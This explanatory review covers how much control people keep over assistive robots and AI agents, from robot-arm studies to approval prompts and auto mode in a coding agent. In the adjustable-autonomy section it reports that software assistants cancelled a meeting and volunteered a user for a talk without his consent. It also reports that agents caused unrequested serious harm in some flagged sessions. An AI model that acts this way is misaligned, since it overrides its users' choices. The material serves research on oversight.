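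The joystick records suggest that some of the dislike was about the robot's movements themselves. People who preferred the new method let the robot do most of the work and corrected it occasionally. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the new method, probably because the robot was taking a route they would not have chosen. For them, the new method grasped objects faster but did not fully match what they wanted. In a follow-up paper, *Minimizing user cost for shared autonomy*, Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa (2016) argued that treating the person and the robot as independent decision makers often leads to frustrating behaviour, and proposed modelling how each affects the other.

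### Letting people set the weight themselves

If people differ in how much help they want, a designer could let them control α. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, gave 24 people a joystick and a dial that set α. The robot's commands always pointed straight at the correct object, so it didn't have to guess the goal. The joystick still set the speed, and the arm stopped when the user let go. With the dial at 1, the robot controlled the direction and the user controlled only the speed.

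In the first part of the study, the researchers set α without telling participants its value. After trying each of five levels from 0 to 1, participants rated statements about their sense of agency, such as that the arm moved as if it "was obeying my will". As α rose, these ratings fell and the arm's path, whose length was the study's measure of performance, generally became shorter.

Across all the trials, people with stronger feelings of agency tended to have longer paths, with a correlation of 0.52. This doesn't mean that feeling in control made them steer badly, because the researchers varied α, which affected both the feeling and the path. Some people at high settings had nearly ideal paths and still rated their agency above the neutral midpoint, so the trade-off was not absolute.

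Participants could usually tell apart two settings that differed by 0.2 but not by 0.1, so a dial marked in hundredths would be far more precise than they could feel.

In the second part, participants set the dial themselves and could turn it at any time. Each made eight attempts to grasp either a bottle or a golf ball on a tee, which required more exact positioning. In 54% of the 192 attempts, the average setting was at or near 0.5. In 20% it was around 1, and in 5% it was at 0.

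The dial started at 0.5 every time, so the first of these figures may not reflect a preference for equal shares. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position may have biased the choices. In two thirds of the attempts, participants did not touch the dial after starting, and in only 16% did they make a change large enough to notice. The researchers suspect that adjusting it during a grasp took too much attention. If so, a control over the amount of help can add to the workload that the help is supposed to reduce.

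The extremes of assistance are more informative because people had to choose them. They chose full assistance about four times as often as none, although it gave them the least sense of agency. However, the circumstances favoured full assistance because the robot could not pick the wrong object and users fully controlled the speed.

### People with motor impairments

Most of the people in these studies did not need a robot arm. Someone who can't lift a cup unaided may care more about speed and effort, or about doing what she can herself. The few studies of such users are small, and their results do not all agree.

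Gopinath and colleagues let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust the robot's help between attempts by asking for "more" or "less". An operator then changed three numbers in the arbitration rule: the confidence at which the robot started helping, the confidence at which its help reached the maximum, and that maximum. Participants tried preset levels of help beforehand, including a high one, and spent about ten minutes on the adjustments for each of two tasks.

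In seven of the 34 rounds of adjustment, people settled on a setting that was clearly slower for them than the high preset, and in 14 they switched joystick modes more often. Since they had already tried the high preset and could have asked for it, speed and low effort can't have been all they wanted. In the other 27 rounds, though, their own settings were not clearly slower, so most of the time they gave up little or no speed.

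For the second task, everyone started from the setting they had chosen for the first. The injured users then asked for more help on average, and the uninjured users asked for less, even though having less help made them slower. Four injured people are too few to generalise from, but the difference is a reason not to design these arms around the preferences of university volunteers.

A longer trial compared manual control with almost complete automation. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned ten people with spinal cord injuries to one of the two modes for three weekly sessions. The manual group directed the robot hand's position and rotation. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the robot fetched it from a shelf.

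Manual control was less efficient and more variable. The manual group took longer and used more clicks when the object was on the low shelf, while the object's height made no reliable difference to the automatic group. Yet the automatic group was not more satisfied, according to a questionnaire about the device's effect on users' competence, adaptability and self-esteem. Collier and colleagues, summarising the trial's later journal article, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), report that average satisfaction was higher in the manual group. Each person used only one mode, so nobody in the trial chose between them.

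These users liked manual control, while people in another study preferred aggressive assistance. Dragan and Srinivasa think this is because the tasks differed in difficulty, so automation saved much more time in one study than in the other. Their explanation fits their own finding that opinions split only on easy tasks, but it fits less well with Javdani and colleagues' experiment, in which people saved a significant amount of time and still did not prefer the faster system.

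Feeding is a more personal task than fetching objects from a shelf. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues tested a robot that picks up pieces of fruit with a fork and brings them to a person's mouth. In the least automated version, the user chose the angle at which the fork entered the fruit, when the robot approached, and the angle at which it offered the bite. Other versions automated one of these choices, for example by having the robot approach when a camera detected an open mouth.

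In the laboratory, ten people with mobility impairments had no clear preference for either more automation or making all the choices themselves. Eight others, who watched videos of the robot online, leaned toward the version with the least automation, especially if they expected frequent errors, but this result was not statistically significant. The study suggests that taking choices away does not automatically please people, but it does not show that they want as much control as possible.

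People with milder limitations tended to expect more of the robot, so a robot that satisfies someone who depends on it for every meal might disappoint someone who can partly manage alone.

Zhou and colleagues also visited the home of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who had years of experience with robot arms. He steered with his shoulders, using a controller with large joysticks. On the real arm, combined control reduced his task times by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged. But he rated the workload of manual control at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the three rules, and ranked manual control first on both the real arm and in simulation.

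His expertise may explain this, since manual control was about half as demanding for him as for the average participant, so he had less to gain from help. He had also received no training with the combined system and didn't know which rule was active, which would make the arm harder to predict. More practice might have changed his mind.

### Is control part of what the user wants?

A success rate measures whether the cup reached the plate but not who steered, which may be part of the goal for some people. Suppose a man wants a robot to help him feed himself, and to him that means deciding when each bite comes. A robot that brings every piece of fruit safely to his mouth at its own pace has missed part of what he wanted, even though its success rate would be perfect.

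People might instead want control to guard against the robot's mistakes. Someone who has seen the arm head for the wrong object has good reason to keep close control of the joystick. Her goal is still just to have the cup on the plate, so her wish for control should fade as the robot proves reliable, whereas it wouldn't if she valued steering for its own sake.

The studies contain evidence for both motives. Students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study lost trust in aggressive assistance after it went wrong, and people who watched the feeding robot online leaned toward less automation when they expected errors. In Collier and colleagues' study, where the robot could not choose the wrong object, participants often chose full assistance. All three results are what we would expect if people want control to guard against the robot's mistakes.

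The uninjured users in Gopinath and colleagues' study are harder to explain this way. They reduced the robot's help as they gained experience, even though they became slower. They may have valued doing the task themselves, or just enjoyed the challenge, since a few extra seconds didn't matter in a laboratory. Someone who uses the arm to eat three meals a day might choose differently.

None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give people repeated experience with a robot that almost never fails and then check whether those who had wanted control still wanted it. The three-week trial was long enough for people to get used to the arm, but each person used only one mode, so it could not show whether anyone's preference changed.

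Treating control as part of the user's intent also makes fidelity harder to measure. If every wish to feel in control counts as intent, then feeling strongly in control counts as high fidelity, and researchers can't detect a system that makes people feel in control while giving them the wrong result. It is safer to ask exactly what the user wants to decide. The man with the feeding robot may care about the timing of each bite but not the angle of the fork. Researchers can then check whether he decided the timing, and ask separately how he felt about it.

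Designers could build such preferences into the robot's calculations. Javdani and colleagues' cost function includes a penalty for departing from the user's command, but in their experiment the penalty was the same for everyone. Multiplying it by a personal weight would make the robot follow some people more closely and help others more. The system might estimate that weight by asking whether a user would spend an extra five seconds to guide the hand herself.

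Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, likewise concluded that arbitration should depend on the individual user as well as the robot's confidence. The weight would probably also need to change over time, since people in Gopinath and colleagues' study revised their settings between tasks within a single session of about an hour and a half.

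## Choosing how much to delegate, from autopilots to AI agents

A robot arm can blend its commands with the user's many times a second. An agent that schedules meetings or writes software usually can't, because decisions such as whether to cancel a meeting have no middle option. With adjustable autonomy, the user and the agent can pass such decisions back and forth as they work. But each handover takes time, and the person who receives the decision may be busy or may not know that anyone is waiting.

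### Handing over a decision

Around 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California built software assistants for members of their own group. The assistants, all called Friday, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered people for talks. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes what went wrong.

Each assistant learned from its user's earlier answers which decisions to make alone and which to leave to the user. When it left a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute time limit, after which the assistant decided alone. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied in time, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting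 by five minutes almost 50 times.

A time limit guarantees an answer, but the answer may be poor. If an assistant asks whether its user is coming because it lacks that information, it will usually still lack it five minutes later.

Scerri and his co-authors decided to plan the whole sequence of handovers in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. They write H(5)A for a strategy that gives a human five minutes to decide before the agent does. A strategy can also include steps that buy time, such as postponing the meeting. Leaving aside the cost of those steps, its expected utility to the team is:

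expected utility = sum over all possible decision times of [probability of a decision at that time × (quality of the decision − cost of waiting until then)]

Suppose a manager is running late and her colleagues need to know whether she is coming. Her own answer is worth 10 to the group, and her agent's guess is worth 6 because it is sometimes wrong. Each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5, and after 20 minutes people give up and leave. There is a 60% chance that she replies after four minutes, a 20% chance after 14, and a 20% chance that she never replies. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes subtracts 1, but people can do other things in the meantime.

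| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | 6 | 6.0 |
| Ask her and keep waiting | 0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.2 × (10 − 7) + 0.2 × (0 − 10) | 3.4 |
| Ask her, then decide after five minutes | 0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.4 × (6 − 2.5) | 6.2 |
| Postpone the meeting, ask her, then decide after 15 minutes | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 | 8.2 |

With these made-up figures, asking with a five-minute limit is barely better than not asking. Postponing is best because it gives her more time to reply for a small penalty. If that penalty were 4, perhaps because a client was already in the room, the value of postponing would fall to 5.2 and the five-minute limit would be the better choice. Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or waiting compares the options at a single moment, whereas this calculation also covers what to do if nobody answers.

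For months, the research group used a version of Friday that planned ahead in this way, and it made thousands of decisions. Scerri and colleagues report that the decisions were consistently sensible, although they were judging a system they had built. Some users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using the same approach to decide when today's agents should act, ask for information or authorisation, or return control. The calculation would then have to include whether an action is reversible and whether the user is available. The paper also argues that agents should still respect the limits their users have chosen as they become more autonomous.

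### Letting the user set the level

Friday itself worked out when to hand over a decision. Engineers call this adaptive automation. In adaptable automation, the user changes the level of automation. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, favour the adaptable kind and model it on the way people delegate to each other. They argue that the person and the machine need a shared model that breaks the task into smaller and smaller parts, so that the person can delegate at any level of detail.

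Their metaphor is a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play by name, and the players know what to do. The coach can also change only one player's route. Similarly, a manager might tell an agent to "run the launch announcement", which covers drafting, translating and sending it. She could also specify just the part she cares about, such as not sending it until the Lisbon team has approved the text.

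Delegation therefore lets users choose how finely to control each part of a task. The manager can be precise about Lisbon's approval without supervising the translation.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) tested a simple version of this idea in three experiments. Participants played capture the flag with up to eight simulated robots against a team of the same size. They controlled their robots by choosing automated plays, by setting points for each robot to travel to, or by doing both. The results gave early support to delegation, but the game had simple goals and few plays.

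Adaptable automation also gives the user another task, such as setting the dial in Collier and colleagues' robot-arm study. Users with a heavy workload may need more automation but be too busy to ask for it.

### What happens when automation fails

People also need to be able to take back control when the automation fails. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, several in aviation or process control, that compared two or more degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means an outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

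| Outcome | Average score |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance when it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved results while it worked and made them worse when it failed. Workload fell with more automation in six of the 12 experiments that measured it, rose in two and had no relationship to automation in four.

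The trade-off was much stronger when the comparison was between a system that only analysed information and one that also chose what to do. In those experiments, the average score was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for taking over after a failure. Each average comes from at most six experiments, so its exact size means little. A plausible reason for the pattern is that people who choose the actions themselves keep better track of what is going on. If an agent fails after only comparing hotels for a manager, she can book one herself, but if it has been booking and cancelling rooms for an hour, she must first find out what it has done.

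Most of the experiments tested students. The ranking method treated any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie, which could hide real effects in small studies. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. The findings may also matter less for office work than for flying, since someone who takes over a half-finished hotel booking usually has time to read through it.

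### Losing track of the mode

A system with several levels of automation can also confuse people about which one is active. A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an aircraft whose pilots used the same display to set either a rate or an angle of descent. A rate of 2,500 feet a minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost identical on it.

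Simple devices change mode only when the user tells them to. Autopilots can also change mode by themselves, for example on reaching a certain altitude. The same command can also have different effects depending on the situation, which, according to Sarter and Woods, contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the plane was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, so his command also switched the autopilot to a mode that set the engines to idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The plane descended too fast, and the crew discovered the reason only 10 seconds before impact.

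Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 13 of them did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they did not switch it off. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he was just following the standard procedure and didn't understand what the automation was doing. The researchers had filled the flight with events to test the pilots' understanding, so these figures don't show how often such errors happen on ordinary flights.

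Adding modes gives users more choice over how the system works, but they then have to remember which mode is active and what would change it. Sarter and Woods suggest fewer, simpler modes as one remedy.

### Editing an AI agent's plan

Many AI agents write a plan before they act. Users can intervene by editing the plan or by checking each action as the agent carries it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both in an experiment with 248 people recruited online.

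The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. In the first, the agent planned and acted alone. In the second, people could add, delete, rewrite or split steps of the plan before the agent carried it out. In the third, people could not change the plan, but they checked each action and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different one. People in the fourth group could edit the plan and also check each action.

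Everyone worked on the same six tasks in a simulation, so the agent spent no real money and made no real bookings. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was correct. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Task | Agent's plan | Agent alone | User edits plan | User checks actions | User does both |
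|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant, but the effects were opposite in different tasks. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. People who could edit the plan sometimes split the step and solved the problem. Those who could only check actions never succeeded, because they could not add the missing step.

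In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan didn't help. Checking the actions raised the share of people who got the right trip from 6% to only 23%.

Editing did the most damage when the plan was already right. In the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75%. Across all six tasks, average plan quality was 3.8 out of 5 without editing, and 3.6 and 3.7 in the two groups that could edit. The true harm may have been slightly greater, since the researchers excluded four participants as outliers for producing too many poor plans.

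Some of this damage probably came from the editor's rules. Participants had to learn that each main step would become exactly one action, and a sensible description that broke this rule could cause the agent to make mistakes. He and colleagues suggest showing users the action each step would produce while they edit.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that got the result wrong in about a third of cases even with a high-quality plan. The success rates are therefore out of date, and a current agent might do all six tasks reliably. The ways people helped and harmed the agent's work depend less on the model.

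Being involved did not make people better at judging when to trust the agent. Participants said whether they trusted each plan, and the researchers counted an answer as right if the person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half of the answers were right in every group. On the currency task, no more than 27% were right in any group, because most people trusted a plan that could not work. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice", and a neatly numbered plan can look correct even when it leaves out half the task.

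Involvement also made the work feel harder. Planning raised people's ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People who could edit plans were less confident in them but no better at telling good plans from bad ones, so their doubt doesn't seem to have come from better judgment.

### When stepping in helps

Whether a user's intervention helps depends on how often the agent is right, and on how often the user fixes errors or breaks things that were correct. Let a be the probability that the agent's result is right if the user leaves it alone. Suppose that users fix a share f of wrong results and break a share b of right ones. The success rate after they intervene is:

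a − ab + (1 − a)f

Intervention therefore improves the average result only if:

(1 − a)f > ab

User intervention fixes as many results as it breaks when the agent's success rate is a = f / (f + b), where f is the share of errors users fix and b is the share of correct results they break. For example, if users fix 30% of errors and break 5% of correct results, the break-even point is 0.3 / 0.35, or about 0.86. Intervention then raises the success rate to 69% if the agent is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to about 92% if the agent is right 95% of the time.

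The data from He and colleagues allow a rough estimate for their participants. The agent never succeeded alone in the currency task, so the 10% success rate among people who edited its plan suggests that editing fixed about a tenth of failures (f = 0.1). If the same f applied to the alarm task, the fall in success from 95% to 75% would imply that editing spoiled about 22% of the runs that would have succeeded (b = 0.22). Plan editing would then help only if the agent was right less than about a third of the time. A similar calculation from the Japan and alarm tasks suggests that checking actions would help only if the agent was right less than about 70% of the time.

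These estimates combine different tasks and different people, and the effect of checking actions in the alarm task was not statistically significant, so they should not be used to predict other cases. They illustrate why the same kind of involvement can help with one task and harm another. They also suggest that users need to make fewer mistakes as agents improve. When an agent is 60% accurate, users who fix 30% of its errors can break up to 20% of its correct results before their involvement lowers overall accuracy. When the agent is 95% accurate, that limit falls to about 1.6%.

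All this assumes that the right answer is known, which may not be true when users have private goals. Even the tasks in the experiment were less clear than they seem. The alarm task was to set a weekday alarm for 7:30 a.m., then change Thursday's to 8:00 p.m. The flight request was for tomorrow, although it mentioned a meeting next Wednesday. Someone who "corrected" either request would have broken a plan that the researchers considered right, but a real user might have wanted that correction.

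For a user with her own goals, the value of a should be the probability that the agent does what she wants, which may be far below its test score. An agent that books flights might find a valid morning flight every time but often choose an airport she dislikes. Her changes would then bring the booking closer to her intent, even if a researcher scoring against a fixed answer counted them as errors.

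The condition also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, and users again catch 30% of wrong actions and block 5% of correct ones. They would block about 167 correct actions for every wrong one they stopped. That would be a bad way to review spelling corrections, but it might be worthwhile for commands that could erase a company's database. In both cases, checking would also take users' time.

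### Approving every action or stepping in when needed

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were fine, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

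To find out whether people were checking requests, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers were even less likely to notice the command after answering many requests. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this difference may reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since those who approved quickly could get there sooner. If repetition does make people less careful, f, the share of errors they catch, falls as they use the control more often. Asking for approval more often could then take up more of the user's time while they catch fewer errors per request.

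The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The 89% figure also doesn't measure how often the checker blocks harmless commands (b in the formula). The developer Willison (2026) agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant confirmation doesn't make people safer, but points out that the checker would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

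Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action. A plan is easier to judge against a goal than a line of code is, and users see fewer plans. Reviewing a plan also lets users say what they want. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions, found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

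This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that checking actions helped more consistently than editing plans. But their participants were working toward goals the researchers had written, so they had little to add to a correct plan. A programmer may reject a workable plan because she wants a different feature or a simpler design. The rejection rate therefore can't show how many plans were bad, or how many improved after the user objected.

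Users who seemed to know more about their task got more work out of each instruction. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice's, and experts' sessions were about twice as likely to end in success that Anthropic could verify. Experts may succeed because they give precise goals and leave the details to the agent. However, a language model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

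Instead of approving each action, users can let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people move toward this approach as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next stop.

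Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, and the combination does suggest that experienced users are still watching. But users who review every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, so they need to interrupt it less. People who kept using the product for hundreds of sessions may also have been different to begin with from those who gave up. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical information or correct a mistake (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

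The agent can also hand back control. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches.

Stepping in works only if the user notices the problem while she can still fix it. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before those actions would ask about once every 125 actions. Its user would be more likely to read each request, but the agent would have to recognise which actions were irreversible.

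In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval requests with an intermediate approach called auto mode. An automated checker lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In Scerri and colleagues' terms, this is a transfer-of-control strategy, but repeated blocks trigger the final handover instead of a time limit.

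Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so they may have used the two for different kinds of work. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer.

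Auto mode could also cause the kind of confusion that Sarter and Woods found in cockpits. Many users have created rules that let certain commands run without approval, and 43% have rules broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who returns to manual approval to be more careful could therefore let the agent run commands that neither she nor the checker has reviewed.

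## How more controls and corrections can make results worse

People who edited an agent's correct plan sometimes broke it, and sliders can cause side effects. Controls can also make results worse even when they work as designed, because users may judge a change by the few examples they see, misjudge what will help them, ask for too much at once or take too long to reveal what they want.

### Fixing the examples on the screen

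In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with some training in machine learning to improve a classifier that labeled film reviews as positive or negative based on the words and short phrases they contained. Each word or phrase was a feature, and removing a feature made the classifier ignore it.

For each participant, the researchers trained a classifier with about 6,460 features on 400 reviews. The participant then looked at 56 of the most informative words, one at a time, and decided whether to keep each one. The screen showed ten snippets of reviews containing the word and how well the classifier would do, with and without the word, on another 100 reviews. Each time the participant removed a word, the system retrained the classifier without it.

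The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reviews labelled positive that really were positive with the share of positive reviews that the classifier found. On the 100 reviews used for feedback, the average score rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 other reviews, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that participants made the classifier worse. It does suggest that the classifier got no better at labelling reviews in general, even though participants spent an average of 17 minutes on it and watched a score go up.

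The feedback misled them because 100 reviews is a small sample. A change that happens to fix two or three of those reviews looks like progress, even if it doesn't help with other reviews. Someone who accepts many such changes ends up fitting the classifier to those particular reviews, which statisticians call overfitting.

However, a word's emotional tone influenced participants more than the score did, and only about half of their word removals were consistent with the score. Tone is also an unreliable guide. For example, "Oscar" sounds neutral but can be a strong sign of praise in a film review.

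A manager could make the same mistake with a writing tool. If one draft announcement leaves out the head of the Lisbon team, she might add a standing instruction to name the head of every team. That would fix the draft but clutter the next 20 announcements with names.

Wu and colleagues also ran about 97,000 simulations with different datasets, types of classifier and ways of choosing features. On average, the changes did not reliably help. They tended to help with only 500 examples and to hurt with 5,000. Users' corrections may therefore be most useful while a system still has little data.

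Before deciding on each word, these participants saw a preview of the predicted score for both choices. The preview did not protect them because it came from the same 100 reviews each time. A better preview would use fresh examples, or at least many more of them. The researchers proposed other remedies, such as showing users the model's overall behaviour before inviting changes and treating their decisions as suggestions rather than commands, but did not test them.

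*AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019) tested a way of giving people a wider view, using a tool that lets them explore a whole collection of data visually while they teach a classifier. In the early stages of training, the tool helped people build classifiers about as good as those they built with other ways of finding examples. They needed fewer labelled examples, and their features generalised better. The benefit is therefore mainly a saving in work.

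### Correcting a profile of one's own interests

In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) tested whether people do better when the subject is their own interests. They used a news site called YourNews, which built a profile of each reader from keywords in the articles they had opened, then ranked other articles by how closely they matched it. In one version, readers could see the keywords, remove or restore them with a click, and add their own, and the ranking changed immediately. The other version used the same kind of profile but hid it.

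Ten graduate students acted as analysts collecting articles for two reports, one on school security after a series of shootings and one on contaminated food. Each student used the editable profile for one report and the hidden profile for the other. The researchers had people rate the articles for relevance and list the main events a good report should cover.

| Quality of the students' reports | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
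|---|---|---|
| Selected articles that were relevant | 87% | 75% |
| Main events covered, school security | 78% | 71% |
| Main events covered, contaminated food | 75% | 60% |

Students who edited more also tended to get worse recommendations. On school security, two students changed nothing, and 94% and 100% of their top 20 recommendations were relevant. Another removed 15 keywords and added one, and only 30% of that student's were relevant. This pattern doesn't prove that editing made the recommendations worse, because someone with a poor list has more reason to edit. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because the researchers assigned the versions at random, but ten students is a small group.

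The students may have removed some keywords to push down stories they had already read, which the site kept recommending. If so, part of the measured harm arose because the researchers rated articles for relevance, while the students wanted relevant articles they hadn't read. But this can't easily explain why the finished reports covered fewer events, since the students needed to find new ones.

Ahn and colleagues had expected instant updates and one-click undo to let people learn from their mistakes, but neither prevented the poorer results. The researchers think students could not tell when the recommendations had got worse and so had no reason to undo anything.

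The results fit an earlier study by Waern (2004), as summarised by Ahn and colleagues, in which readers improved poor or incomplete profiles but usually harmed good ones, and could not tell which were which. In a study of search engines, by contrast, people did 15% better when they could see and change the extra terms that the system added to their searches. A search begins with only a few words, so the user often has much more information than the system about what they want. A news site that has recorded dozens of articles someone has read may already have a good profile, which that person's changes could make worse.

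In the YourNews study, leaving the profile alone was the better default. Removing keywords appeared to do about four times as much harm as adding them, although that estimate comes from very few people. A site could let readers add interests without deleting any, but the researchers did not test this. A feed that accepts plain-language requests would spare readers guessing which keywords matter. They would still need to judge whether the new selection was better, and the students seem to have had trouble with that.

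### Too many instructions at once

Someone who knows exactly what she wants can still ask for too much. Suppose the manager gives her writing tool 50 instructions, covering everything from length and tone to the company's preferred spellings. If the tool keeps each instruction with probability p, and keeping one has no effect on the others, the probability that it keeps all n of them is:

probability of keeping all n = pⁿ

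If the tool has a 98% chance of following each instruction, independently of the others, it follows all the instructions in a list of 10 about 82% of the time, because 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. With 50 instructions, it follows them all only 36% of the time. To follow all 50 in 90% of drafts, it would need to be 99.8% reliable on each one.

A 98% success rate is realistic for an easy instruction. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o reached that rate when its only instruction was to include particular keywords. When asked for a certain number of sentences, it succeeded only 73% of the time.

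The formula can make long lists look worse than they are. With 50 instructions, the tool would still follow 49 on average. That is a good result for the manager if the missed instruction only leads to an awkward spelling, but not if it leads the tool to reveal a confidential launch date.

Real models can do better than the example on short lists and much worse on long ones. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had models write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Five rules, including an exact closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs, were always the same. The rest required or banned particular words. Each model's percentage below comes from 160 essays.

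| Number of rules | All kept if p is always 0.98 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| 20 | 67% | 75% | 83% | 59% |
| 40 | 45% | 24% | 31% | 12% |
| 80 | 20% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as it did with 10, it would have followed all 40 about 77% of the time. It actually did so 24% of the time, so its reliability on each rule fell as the list grew. Part of the reason may be that more required words are harder to fit into a short essay.

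In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on their IFScale test, which asks for a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500 words, the best model included 68% of them, missing about 160. As the lists grew, models increasingly left words out instead of using a related form, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

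Newer models do better on this test. When the software company Arize repeated it in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, current models included all 500 words. Arize had to build a list of 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began omitting words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of them at most list lengths up to 5,000. On very long lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through and wrote that the request was impractical.

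Yet GPT-5.5 struggled with far shorter lists of harder instructions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with one to 12 instructions at a time, drawn from 36 types. A typical request was for an essay with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e" and no word longer than eight letters. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven or more instructions, it followed them all less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half at three instructions or fewer.

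Including a required word is among the easiest instructions to follow because the model can do it once and move on. To meet a word count or control the length of every sentence, the model has to keep track throughout the text. In Vasileva's test, models' ability to follow structural instructions declined about twice as fast as their ability to follow instructions about particular words. Rules such as avoiding the letter "e" are rarely needed in practice, so these scores don't predict how a model will handle an ordinary style guide. But they do show that success with 5,000 keywords is weak evidence of success with seven demanding rules.

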